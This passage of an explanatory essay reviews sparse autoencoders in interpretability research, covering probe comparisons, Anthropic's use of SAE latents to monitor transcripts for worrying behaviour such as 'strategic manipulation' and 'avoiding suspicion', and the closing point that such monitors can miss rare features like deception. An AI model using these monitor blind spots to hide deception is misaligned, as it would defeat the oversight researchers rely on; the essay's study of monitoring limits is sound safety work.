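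Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. These results fit the linearity assumption better than the sparsity assumption, because a single direction was enough to detect harmful requests but was not among the SAE's latents. Smith and colleagues note that the network may not store harmful intent as a basic concept, in which case the probe combines many other concepts and the SAE may be working as intended.

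Researchers also dispute whether SAEs are useful for steering, which means changing a model's behavior by editing its activations. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) mentions a paper whose title claims that even simple baselines outperform SAEs, and a reply whose title claims the opposite.

### What the laboratories do now

After their tests, Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, without abandoning the method, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. SAE latents had helped them notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as ending in brackets, so a probe could have learned the formatting instead of the intent. They thought they could plausibly have found this without SAEs, given more time. They also saw promise in Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design, but Korznikov and colleagues later found these among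 the three designs that recovered few features from artificial data.

Anthropic still uses SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them a valuable tool for characterizing safety behaviors. Anthropic's researchers look for transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, identify the active latents, and use some of these to monitor other transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used to inspect its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports latents with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

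According to the same update, an SAE gives separate results for every token, so even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of activations to interpret, and many latents concern uninteresting matters such as syntax. One experimental remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before applying the SAE. In a test on an open model, a language model judge preferred the averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when the judge had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged latents and 95% with ordinary latents, which often contain specific words from the text.

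Anthropic is also developing alternatives. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) says that SAEs and related tools taught the company's researchers a great deal but "don't speak for themselves", and introduces a method that turns activations into text.

Toy models are still part of this research. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study connections that superposition creates between features. In the two-feature example, WᵀW contains a weight of −1 from the first feature to the second output, although the features are unrelated. Olah and colleagues consider such weights a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to a general account of a model.

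### What "productive" measures

In the comments on *Quick Paper Review*, the reviewer wrote that the toy models of superposition have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading laboratory uses SAEs in production. The reviewer added that this work needs far less mathematics than the Tensor Programs papers, and that its more mathematical successors did not produce the useful part.

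By this measure, a theory is productive if a laboratory has adopted a technique derived from it. Anthropic's statements support the claim that SAEs are in use. It is less clear how much credit the toy model deserves, because researchers had applied similar methods to transformers by 2021, and neuroscientists used sparse coding to explain the visual cortex in 1996. The toy model gave a reason to expect the method to work and made it popular. Elhage and colleagues also relied on the theory of deep linear networks, so the simpler and heavier theories are not entirely competitors. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics and interpretability to support each other.

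Wide adoption also doesn't establish predictive success. Interpretability researchers use SAEs more widely than the results against simple baselines justify, whereas μP made correct predictions about learning rates. μP has the better record if "productive" means yielding successful quantitative predictions about large networks, but the reviewer has a good case for the toy model if it means giving researchers something new to investigate.

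A tool can be useful even if its assumptions are partly false, as long as its users can check the results another way. When SAE latents pointed to a formatting problem in a dataset, Smith and colleagues could look at the dataset. If the latents had been wrong, checking would only have wasted some time. Similarly, someone who wants to use a latent as a monitor can test it on labeled transcripts and compare it with a linear probe, whether or not the latent matches a true feature of the network.

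Treating the absence of a latent as evidence is much riskier. An auditor who finds no active latent for deception might conclude that the model is not deceiving anyone. This conclusion is justified only if the SAE has found all the relevant features, including rare ones. The artificial data show that an SAE can miss most of the rare features even when linearity and sparsity hold exactly.
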